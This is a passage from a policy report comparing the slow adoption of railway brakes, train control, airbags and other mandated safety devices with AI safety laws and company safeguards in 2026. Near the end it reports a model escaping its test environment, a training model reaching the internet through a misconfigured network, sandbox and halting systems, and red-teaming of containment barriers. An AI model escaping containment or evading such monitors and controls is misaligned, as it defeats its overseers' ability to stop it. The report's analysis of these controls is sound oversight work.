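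| | If brakes prevented 10% | If brakes prevented 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in other accidents | 11 | 34 |
| Deaths including Armagh | 91 | 114 |
| Injuries in other accidents | 560 | 1,680 |
| Injuries including Armagh | 820 | 1,940 |

On these assumptions, roughly 90 to 115 passengers died and another 800 to 1,900 were injured because of the delay. Armagh accounts for most of the deaths but no more than a third of the injuries. The lower figure for deaths in other accidents may be too low, since 24 people died at Bullhouse alone and an automatic brake might have saved some of them.

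The estimate leaves out railway staff and any accidents that automatic brakes might have caused by stopping trains unexpectedly. It may also be too optimistic about how quickly companies could have fitted the brakes from 1877, when they had nearly the whole fleet to equip and fewer proven brakes to choose from. If they had needed eight years, the figures for other accidents would be more than a quarter lower, but the Armagh train would still have had automatic brakes four years before the accident.

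### Why goods trains were left out

The Act's brake rule covered only trains carrying passengers, and even these could include unbraked goods vehicles if the Board of Trade allowed it. According to Hansard, the Board's President, Gerald Balfour, said in April 1901 that the regulations did not absolutely prohibit the Highland Railway from attaching a cattle wagon without a continuous brake to a passenger train.

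Ministers did not explain in the debates why they left goods trains out. The bill was a response to passenger deaths, and the fight over couplings had shown that wagon owners could block a measure late in the session. Wagons belonged to many private owners as well as to the railways, so waiting for others to fit the same brake would have been a worse problem than it was for carriages. The American law of 1893 covered freight trains, but Congress passed it largely to protect railroad workers. In Britain, M'Laren said the coupling clause had been the only part of the first bill that made it valuable to railway workers.

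Many British goods trains ran without continuous brakes for at least 67 years after the 1889 law. In 1956 the British Transport Commission, which ran the nationalized railways, chose the automatic vacuum brake as its standard and planned to convert or replace wagons until the whole fleet had it. The benefits reported in Railway Gazette's *British Railways Decision on Brakes* (1956) were mainly commercial. With the new brakes, goods trains could run at up to 60 miles an hour, and because of the faster service the railways would need about 2,000 fewer locomotives.

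## How long do other required safety devices take, and are cost forecasts reliable?

Britain's brake law was not especially slow. The United States passed a law requiring car airbags 22 years after the first official proposal, and one requiring automatic train control nearly 40 years after accident investigators first called for it. Other devices became compulsory quickly and without a disaster. Forecasts of the cost of safety rules are often badly wrong. They are too high more often than too low, but train control cost far more than the American government expected.

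### Positive train control

Positive train control slows or stops a train when the driver fails to. Equipment along the track sends the locomotive its location, its speed limit and how far it may go, and a device on board applies the brakes if the driver exceeds a limit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents but cannot make rules. It first recommended such a train control system after a collision at Darien, Connecticut, killed four people in 1969, according to ISHN, a safety magazine. The Federal Railroad Administration, which makes the rules, thought the system too expensive. According to *A Brief Overview of Legislation and Regulation Leading to Positive Train Control*, it replied to the NTSB in 1998 that the answer was more affordable technology. It also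 warned that a heavy burden on passenger railroads could make them cut services and drive travellers to less safe forms of transport. In 2005 it issued rules for railroads that chose to install train control but did not require any to do so, later explaining that the costs "far outweighed the possible safety benefits".

On 12 September 2008 a commuter train and a freight train collided head-on at Chatsworth, near Los Angeles, killing 25 people and injuring more than 100. Congress made train control compulsory on 16 October and set a deadline of December 2015. The law came 34 days after the collision, less than half the time between Armagh and the British Act.

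The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Positive Train Control* (2015) that most railroads did not expect to meet that deadline. Congress moved the date to the end of 2018. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, railroads that met certain conditions could have up to two more years to finish work other than installing hardware, and GAO found that almost all of them received the extra time. The Federal Railroad Administration (2019) told the Senate that by June 2019 the system was working on 87 per cent of the nearly 58,000 route miles that needed it. The railroads finished in December 2020, twelve years after the law was passed.

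The railroads had a serious argument that train control cost too much. Among the accidents it investigated between 1969 and 2019, the NTSB (2021) counted 154 that train control could have prevented, or about three a year. Installation cost more than $14 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. Over 20 years, that comes to about $230 million for each accident prevented, before any spending on maintenance. If we value a life at $10 million, for illustration, each accident would have to kill 23 people to justify the installation on deaths alone. Chatsworth killed 25, but Darien killed four. This estimate understates the benefits of train control because it leaves out injuries, damage and accidents that the NTSB did not investigate. Even so, a regulator who considered only safety had good reason to refuse to require train control before 2008.

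Supporters answered that the system would also make money. *Positive Train Control*, by Resor, Smith and Patel, reported an estimate of $2.2 billion to $3.8 billion a year in benefits to railroads and their customers. The Mercatus Center's paper, also titled *Positive Train Control*, objected that if railroads expected such gains, it was unclear why they needed a law. The railroads ended up installing a more limited system. The Congressional Research Service noted that a more ambitious version would increase capacity and save fuel, but that no American railroad was installing it, partly because it cost more.

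### Airbags

American regulators took up airbags because most people did not wear the seat belts already in their cars. In July 1969 the federal vehicle-safety agency announced plans to require protection that worked without any action by the occupant. It expected carmakers to comply by installing airbags.

The rule then changed with almost every administration. According to the LSU Law Center, the Ford administration withdrew it, the Carter administration issued a new one for 1982, and the Reagan administration withdrew that in 1981. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the government could not drop the rule without a proper explanation. The next version, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard; Occupant Crash Protection* (1984), required automatic restraints in all new cars from September 1989, unless states containing two-thirds of the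 population passed seat-belt laws first. Carmakers could comply with automatic seat belts, which were cheaper than airbags. In December 1991, Congress required airbags in all new cars from September 1997 and in all new light trucks a year later.

No single disaster prompted that law. By then many buyers wanted airbags, and the three big Detroit carmakers had raised their sales of cars with airbags from about 400,000 in 1989 to nearly two million in 1990. *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004) gives these figures and describes the carmakers' objections.

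Some of those objections were reasonable. An airbag might sit unused for years and then have to inflate within milliseconds, and it might go off during ordinary driving. Cars already had seat belts, so persuading or compelling people to wear them looked like a much cheaper way to save lives. Demand for airbags also seemed weak. General Motors had equipped itself to build more than 100,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s, but it sold just over 10,000.

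Later experience supported part of this case. Early airbags sometimes killed people sitting too close to them, especially children, and NHTSA proposed a redesign in *Motor vehicle safety standards*. *Validating Benefit and Cost Estimates* (Thompson, Segui-Gomez and Graham, 2002) compared the government's 1984 forecast with data from 1997 and found that officials had overestimated how well airbags worked and underestimated how many people would wear belts. Airbags were therefore less cost-effective than forecast, but still a reasonable investment in safety.

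Evans (2003), in *Airbag benefits, airbag costs*, was more sceptical. He put the cost to owners at $54 billion and considered the effect on injuries still uncertain. NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 12,776 lives by August 2003. Those two figures imply a cost of about $4.2 million per life saved, and most of the airbags still had years of use left. The mandate looks worthwhile if NHTSA's count is roughly right, but that count depends on the effectiveness estimates that Evans questioned.

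### Electronically controlled brakes and East Palestine

Electronically controlled brakes receive the driver's command by wire instead of through the air pipe, so all the cars of a freight train brake at almost the same moment. The train stops sooner, and there are fewer of the collisions between cars that Westinghouse had worked to reduce after the Burlington trials.

In 2015, after several oil trains derailed, the Department of Transportation required these brakes on certain trains carrying flammable liquids. It repealed the requirement in 2018, before the first deadline, because it concluded that the costs would exceed the benefits.

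Only weak evidence links the repeal to the February 2023 derailment of a freight train carrying hazardous chemicals at East Palestine, Ohio, though some people blamed the repeal. The rule had applied to trains with at least 70 loaded tank cars of flammable liquid, and this mixed freight train had only a few, so it would not have needed the brakes. The NTSB found that an overheated wheel bearing had caused the derailment, and that the train had passed three detectors without getting a warning in time, as Roll Call (2024) reported. No brake can stop a bearing from overheating. Faster braking might have kept more cars on the rails after the first derailed, but the finding about the bearing does not settle that. The accident also does not show whether the repeal was right for the oil trains that the rule did cover.

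### Devices required without a disaster

In 1983 NHTSA required cars to have a third brake light, mounted high in the centre at the back. It acted on trials rather than an accident, and all cars of the 1986 model year had the light. Lutter (2013) reports in *Regulatory policy* that the trials, which assigned the lights to cars at random, had led officials to expect a 33 per cent reduction in the relevant injuries and damage. When NHTSA compared accident records for cars with and without the light, it found a reduction of less than 5 per cent. The lights also cost more than forecast, but their benefits were still much larger than their costs.

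The light was easier to require than a railway brake because it was a small addition to a new car and worked whether or not other cars had one. The regulator also had evidence of the light's value from experiments and did not have to wait for a crash to provide it.

Requiring a device quickly did not always help. In 1970 the Ford Motor Company proposed an ignition interlock, which would prevent a car from starting until the occupants fastened their seat belts, as an alternative to airbags. Government rules put the interlock in new cars by the 1974 model year. Drivers hated it, and many disconnected the wires. The House of Representatives soon voted by a large margin to cancel the requirement. Carmakers later fitted millions of automatic seat belts to satisfy the 1984 rule. Abeles and colleagues report that these belts could lull people into leaving the separate lap belt undone, which could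 make the system more dangerous than no belt.

### Comparing the delays

The table gives the two lags for each device that the government did not cancel early, with the electronically controlled brake for comparison.

| Device | First official call | Law or rule | Trigger | Final deadline | Legislative lag | Compliance lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British automatic brake | 1877 | 1889 | Armagh | Varied by company | 12 years | About 4 years |
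| Positive train control | After the 1969 Darien collision | 2008 | Chatsworth | December 2020, originally 2015 | Nearly 40 years | 12 years |
| Airbags | 1969 | 1991 | Growing demand from buyers | September 1998 | 22 years | 7 years, new vehicles only |
| Third brake light | Unclear | 1983 | Trials | 1986 models | Unclear | About 2 years, new cars only |
| Electronically controlled brakes | Unclear | 2015, repealed 2018 | Oil-train derailments | None after repeal | Unclear | Never in general use |

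The figures for cars make adoption look faster than it was, because those rules applied only to new vehicles. In 2003, nearly twelve years after Congress required airbags, 54.6 per cent of the cars and light trucks on American roads had them for both the driver and the front passenger. The British Act also covered carriages already in service, so four years was fairly quick.

The figure for train control is harder to interpret. When the NTSB asked for the technology in 1969, railroads could not yet buy it at a reasonable price, and the regulator was still saying so in 1998. If we count from 1998, the legislative lag falls to ten years.

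We cannot use these cases to estimate how often a disaster is necessary, because people are more likely to remember devices associated with one. Suppose governments require 100 devices, ten of them after a disaster. If historians write about nine of those ten but only nine of the other ninety, half the cases they write about will involve a disaster, although the true share is a tenth. Hardly anyone outside the car industry has heard of the 1983 rule on brake lights, for example. Anyone who wants a fairer sample could draw on the 92 evaluations of NHTSA's regulatory programme that Lutter found had been completed since 1973.

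A second bias works in the other direction, because a list of mandates leaves out devices that officials recommended but nobody ever required. The delays for those devices are still growing, so the average for completed cases makes governments look faster than they are.

Accidents that lead to no law are also easy to overlook. After the East Palestine derailment, senators proposed a rail safety bill, but Fortune (2024) reported in June that opposition from Republicans and the railroads had kept it from a vote. The derailment itself killed nobody, which may have made the bill easier to resist.

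### Do governments overreact after a disaster?

Within 34 days of the Chatsworth collision, Congress overturned a judgement about train control that the regulator had held for years, although the collision had not changed the system's cost and added only one accident to a long list. Congress may have been right to give more weight to passengers' lives than the regulator did, but it also prevented the regulator from requiring the system only on the most dangerous lines.

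Viscusi (2024) describes a similar swing in asbestos regulation, prompted by lawsuits rather than a single accident. After a period of inadequate regulation, two federal agencies issued a series of standards that some observers thought too strict. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants also led the Food and Drug Administration to suspend their use until it could resolve the safety questions. These examples show that a government can go from doing too little to doing too much, but not how often this happens, because Viscusi chose them to illustrate the effect of lawsuits.

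A new rule can also fail to address the cause of the accident that inspired it. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, argued in *Takeaways from the NTSB's final report on the East Palestine derailment* that some of the investigators' recommendations did not follow from their findings. A useful check is whether the device would have prevented the accident. Automatic brakes would have prevented the Armagh accident and train control the one at Chatsworth, but electronically controlled brakes would not have prevented the East Palestine derailment. A device that passes this check is not necessarily worth its price, as the figures for train control show.

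### Forecast and actual costs

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) is the best-known comparison of forecast and actual costs. They compared regulators' forecasts for 28 rules, mostly American ones on the environment and workplace safety, with later estimates of their actual costs. They counted a forecast as accurate if it came within 25 per cent. In *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, Simpson (2011) reviewed this study and nine other surveys, two of which appear in the table. The table's last row comes from Lutter.

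| Rules compared | Number | Forecast too high | About right | Forecast too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues | 28 | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| U.S. Office of Management and Budget, 2005 | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| British environmental rules, 2006 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| NHTSA vehicle-safety rules | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The rows overlap, since the 2005 survey includes the vehicle-safety rules and took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues.

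Harrington and colleagues found that regulators often misjudged how much a rule would change. If fewer factories comply than expected, the total cost is lower, but so is the benefit. For ordinary American environmental and workplace rules, forecasts of cost per unit were too low about as often as they were too high. Unexpected inventions also reduced costs. The working paper, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), adds that officials sometimes relaxed a rule after estimating its cost, or deliberately estimated the maximum. Firms also have a reason to correct forecasts that are too low and leave high ones alone.

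Simpson accepted that overestimates are more common but denied that this proves bias. Suppose nine rules cost $50 million each and a tenth costs $550 million. The average is $100 million, so a regulator who forecasts $100 million for every rule is right on average but too high nine times out of ten. Averaging the ratios of forecast to actual cost can also mislead. If a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, an unbiased forecast is $100 million, but the ratio will be either 2 or ⅔, which averages 1.33.

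Simpson found only 18 rules with figures good enough for a proper test. He fitted a line relating forecast costs to later costs. Its slope was 0.95, with a standard error of 0.08, and he could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased. With so few rules, the test could easily have missed a moderate bias. Individual forecasts were very poor, ranging from about a fifth of the later figure to eleven times that figure.

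Forecasts by the regulated industries have a worse record. Simpson cites a 1997 study by Hart Hodges that looked mainly at industry estimates of the cost of twelve environmental and workplace rules. The estimates were too high for all twelve rules, and for eleven they were more than double the later cost.

Airbags fit this pattern, though the carmakers had an explanation. According to Abeles and colleagues, carmakers' estimates from 1976 to 1982 averaged $1,032 a car in 2002 dollars, while estimates by the government, insurers and others averaged $474. Engineers working for NHTSA later took airbag systems apart and priced the components at $284 to $610 for cars built in large numbers, except for one BMW whose system included side airbags.

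Much of the gap came from assumptions about how many airbags would be made. General Motors estimated a cost of $1,036 a car if it fitted 400,000 airbags a year, but only $344 if nearly every car had one. The engineers later found a similar difference for the Ford Tempo, whose airbag cost $1,233 at 25,000 cars a year and $390 at 350,000. Because the proposed rules also allowed automatic belts, carmakers could reasonably assume they would make few airbags. But John DeLorean, a former General Motors executive, argued that the company had also departed from its usual costing method because it opposed the rule.

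Train control, by contrast, cost about three times as much per mile to install as forecast, without adjusting for inflation. In 2010 the Federal Railroad Administration expected installation to cost about $5.5 billion for 69,000 miles of track and maintenance about $820 million a year, according to BLET, a railway union. Installation cost more than $14 billion for about 58,000 miles, or roughly $240,000 a mile instead of $80,000. The Department of Transportation now puts operation and maintenance at 15 to 20 per cent of the capital cost each year, which would be at least $2.1 billion.

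Even the railroads' cost forecast was too low. Occupational Health & Safety's *OIRA Releases Positive Train Control Rule* (2011) reported that they had predicted freight companies would spend $10 billion to $14 billion over 20 years on installation and maintenance combined.

The difference probably arose because carmakers could build the same airbag millions of times and learn to make it more cheaply, while the railroads had to build a new network of trackside equipment, radios and software that worked across dozens of companies. That network is closer to a large public project, a type that Harrington and colleagues note is notorious for costing more than planned. Two cases are not enough to establish a rule, but they suggest that whether a cost forecast is too high or too low may depend on whether the safety device is a mass-produced product or a connected system.

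Nobody can check a forecast that stops a rule from taking effect. The estimate that justified the 2018 repeal of the requirement for electronically controlled brakes on oil trains remains untested, because railroads never had to install the brakes.

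## Which AI safety features does the law require at the end of 2026?

Laws on the most capable AI models mostly require companies to publish, assess and report. The main exception is that China and the European Union both require AI output to be labelled. The EU has also passed a law requiring a way to stop certain AI systems, but has postponed that requirement until December 2027 at the earliest. Companies have voluntarily built systems that halt a model during training or keep it off the internet.

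An AI safety feature is a working property of an AI system, or of the way a company runs it, that prevents or limits harm. A law can require a company to describe such a feature or to have it. Under the British Act of 1878, a railway with no continuous brakes complied by truthfully reporting that it had none, whereas the Act of 1889 let the Board of Trade order it to fit them. We can sort AI laws the same way, by asking whether a company could comply without changing anything about its AI system. Some duties fall in between. If a law requires a company only to "mitigate" a risk, the company cannot comply with paperwork alone, but it can decide what to build.

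### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and for AI systems with particular uses. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it covers companies that put either on the EU market, wherever they are based.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses such a risk. Providers of these models must test them, assess and mitigate serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. These duties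 go beyond writing reports, but the Act does not require a specific device or level of performance. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A code of practice published in July 2025 adds detail. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework, decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and apply suitable safeguards, such as filtering training data or monitoring model outputs. Signing is voluntary, and each company chooses its own safeguards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission presents the code as comparable to a technical standard, but only a formal standard creates a legal presumption that a company has complied. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested a formal standard for general-purpose models.

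The Act's clearest requirement for a safety feature is in its rules for "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in hiring, education or policing, and some that are built into regulated products such as lifts. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to halt it in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Documentation would not satisfy this requirement if the button did not work. Article 12 requires the system to keep automatic logs, and Article 15 requires it to be robust, which providers may achieve with fail-safe plans.

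None of these high-risk rules applies yet. They were due in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. If the new dates hold, the last rules will apply just over four years after the AI Act was published, about as long as British railways took to comply with the Act of 1889.

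One official reason for the postponement was that the technical standards were not ready. The Commission asked two European standards bodies for them in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's timeline lists only one published standard by October 2026, on how a company manages quality. Without standards, a company cannot be sure what kind of stop button will satisfy the law. Colonel Makins made a similar complaint in 1879, when he asked the Board of Trade to say more clearly which brake it preferred.

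In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) called the changes more cosmetic than real and argued that they only gave the EU more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. If that is right, the missing standards are only part of the problem, and companies may ask for another postponement in 2027.

Even after the stop-button rule takes effect, it will cover a tool that ranks job applicants but not a frontier model in training. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. A general-purpose model comes under the high-risk rules only when someone builds it into a system for a use those rules cover.

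The EU already requires one working feature. Under Article 50, providers of systems that generate sound, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. The rule has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and to systems already on the market since 2 December. The accompanying code on marking is voluntary, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT, so providers can choose how to mark their output.

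Two new bans also took effect on 2 December, one on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to 7 per cent of its turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for failing to mark AI output is the same as for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

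### California, New York and Colorado

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers frontier developers, defined as companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

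SB 53 does not specify which safeguards a company must build. But it requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" its framework, so a company that promised a safeguard and then dropped it could be fined. The company may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The possibility of a fine makes these promises more binding than the London and North Western's assurances about its brakes, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little.

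An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers, before they began training the largest models, to build the ability to shut them down fully and promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

New York's RAISE Act lost a similar provision. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amended law requires developers to publish a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so New York has no frontier-model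 rules in force at the end of 2026.

Both states do require features in narrower products. California's AI Transparency Act makes large providers embed a hidden mark in the images, video and sound their systems generate, and offer a free tool for detecting it. The legislature postponed the start from January to August 2026. Both states also have laws on companion chatbots, which are designed to sustain a relationship with the user. Operators must have procedures for responding to suicidal users and remind users that they are talking to a machine.

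Colorado has cut back its requirements the most. Its AI Act of 2024 required companies to guard against discrimination by systems that make important decisions about people, such as hiring. The legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026 and then replaced it. The governor signed the new law on 14 May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits against the old one by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The new law relies mainly on notifying the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

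### Can the federal government override state laws?

No federal statute overrides state AI laws in general, but Broadband Breakfast lists three attempts by the Trump administration to weaken them. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict.

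EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel a state law. No court has yet ruled on the administration's theory. The order can influence legislators who fear a lawsuit or losing a grant, whether or not a court would uphold it.

Congress has considered a statute. A House draft in June would have suspended state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). In July its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its requirements include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Most of these duties concern documents, though an audit could reveal that a safeguard does not work. In August, Representative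 Suhas Subramanyam asked for language on containment, meaning measures that keep a model inside its test environment (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Adding it would bring the bill closer to requiring a working feature.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from creating new obligations for AI developers on risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. A state law requiring a shutdown system does not obviously fall into any of these areas, so the bill might leave states free to pass one. In November Trahan proposed an alternative that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, writes that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January and expects the patchwork of state laws to continue.

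### China

China requires more working features than the United States, but they mainly control what AI systems say. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it and take steps such as retraining the model. Illegal content includes some political speech, so some of these controls are not safety features in the sense used here.

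Chinese officials have also set numerical targets for these controls. In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document instructing providers to compile test questions and measure how their models respond. A model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. The second limit is like a test that a train's brakes don't come on when they aren't needed. The document is not itself a law, but companies follow it to register their services.

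Since September 2025 China has also required labels on AI-generated content. Providers must add one label that people can see or hear and another in the file's metadata, which online platforms must check. A compulsory national standard specifies details such as the size of lettering on images. Neither set of rules has its own scale of fines, so regulators use the penalties in other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data.

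| Law | Position in December 2026 | Documents and reports | Working features | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Technical documents, risk assessments, incident reports | Risk mitigation and cybersecurity, with no device specified | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Technical and risk documents | Stop function, automatic logs, robustness | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
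| EU marking rule | In force | None | Machine-readable marks on output | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports | None specified, but large developers must follow their own frameworks | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Safety framework, incident reports | None specified | $1 million, then $3 million |
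| China's generative AI measures | In force | Security assessment, registration | Controls on illegal content | Set by other laws |
| China's labelling rules | In force | None | Visible and hidden labels | Set by other laws |

### What companies do by choice

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the company's safeguards in unusual detail, dividing a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarized the document in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating the model and monitoring what it does, because it does not yet trust alignment, meaning training a model to behave as its developers intend, to prevent harm by itself.

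Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Three barriers separate the model from the internet. A sandbox limits what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the computer underneath, and a network boundary cuts off the whole cluster of computers. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models look for ways through these barriers. The ban does not extend to later stages. When employees start using a model in their ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code.

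OpenAI can also halt its research models centrally. The system, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. The delay occurs because those computers briefly store the result of the last check on whether a job may continue. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

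If Control Room fails, the models stop. The design is fail-safe, like the automatic brake, but only against a failure of the control system. If a model misbehaves while Control Room is working, monitoring software or a person still has to detect the problem and order a stop.

Waiting for a person to stop a model can take far longer than 35 seconds. On 20 September, a model in training got limited access to the internet through a misconfigured part of the network. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI's November document describes an automatic halt when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which removes the need to wait for a person.

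A fixed halting time also allows more to happen when more models are running, much as a train travels further in the same time at a higher speed. OpenAI has had as many as 10,000 agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, work together on one mathematics problem. In 35 seconds, 10,000 agents can do about 97 hours of work in total (35 × 10,000 ÷ 3,600).

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week halt to part of the training of its latest model intended for release, and said it was holding back its largest planned training run. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked the pause to a model's escape from its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason: early evidence that its next model might be capable of very serious cyberattacks. The second pause, from 20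 September to 1 October, followed the internet access just described. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it found the cause and added two independent barriers.

These pauses show that a frontier developer can stop valuable work without a legal order, but not that it would stop for longer or when a competitor was about to overtake it. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It regards full safety cases, which are complete, evidence-based arguments about risk, as a goal to work towards. The proposal would require only a document, though a company could hardly write a convincing one without working safeguards.

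OpenAI also lets outsiders examine some of its work. According to 日本時事新聞, third parties test its most capable models before release, and the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published reports on the July escape that preceded the August pause. Like the Board of Trade's inspectors before 1889, these outsiders can investigate and criticize but cannot order changes. The inspectors, however, did not need a railway's permission to enter.

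At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, also agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks, to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below that level. Each company sets its own limits, and the commitments contain no penalties.

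Some voluntary measures overlap with legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets SB 53 and the EU's code, and says that some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements. OpenAI can legally drop those extra practices unless it has promised them in the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow.

### How this compares with British brakes in 1877 and 1878

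By the end of 1878, Britain had official conditions for a good brake, and railways had to report which brakes they had fitted, but the law did not require them to fit any. American law on frontier models has reached roughly the same stage. Companies must describe their safeguards and report serious incidents, but each decides which safeguards to build. The EU has gone further on paper by passing a law that requires a stop function in high-risk systems. For frontier models, EU law is closer to California's but adds a general duty to reduce risks.

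AI laws are stronger in some respects than the British rules of 1878. The Board of Trade could only warn the London and North Western Railway that its chain brake was inadequate. The European Commission can fine a developer that fails to reduce serious risks, and California can seek a penalty from one that breaks its own published promises. The labelling rules in China and the EU already require a feature to work, while no British law at the time required that of continuous brakes.

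The British were ahead in other respects. The Board of Trade wrote a single set of conditions for all the companies, whereas SB 53 lets each developer write its own. The British returns were also easier to compare, because every company counted the carriages it had fitted. Adams could therefore estimate how many years the rest would take. AI companies' frameworks contain no similar count, and California keeps incident reports confidential and publishes only anonymized summaries.

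The largest difference is that no AI safety device has an agreed test like those for train brakes. The Newark trials produced a stopping distance that anyone with a stretch of level track could check. Automatic action was even easier to check, because an inspector could uncouple a carriage and see whether its brake came on. China's refusal-rate test comes closest, but each provider compiles its own questions, and the test measures what a model says, not whether anyone can stop it.

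OpenAI's system suggests a possible test for halting. A rule could require output to stop within a set time of an order and whenever the control system fails, without naming any company's product. The Board of Trade's 1877 conditions for train brakes worked in much the same way. An inspector could check both requirements by giving the order and then switching off the control system. Testing whether the monitoring would detect a misbehaving model in time is much harder, because the model may misbehave in ways nobody has thought to test.

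## Do cost and dependence between firms hold back AI safety features?

Cost has delayed at least one AI safety feature, but it does not look like the main obstacle. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cut the extra computing needed for one safeguard from 23.7 per cent to about 1 per cent between 2025 and 2026. Opponents of AI bills have complained about compliance costs, but also about legal liability, foreign competition and the lack of a federal law. Some features depend on what other firms do, but no AI company has the power over its rivals that people attributed to the London and North Western Railway.

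### What a safeguard costs to run

The best-measured example is Anthropic's classifiers, programs that check users' requests and a model's answers and block any that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are a second line of defence against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's safety training.

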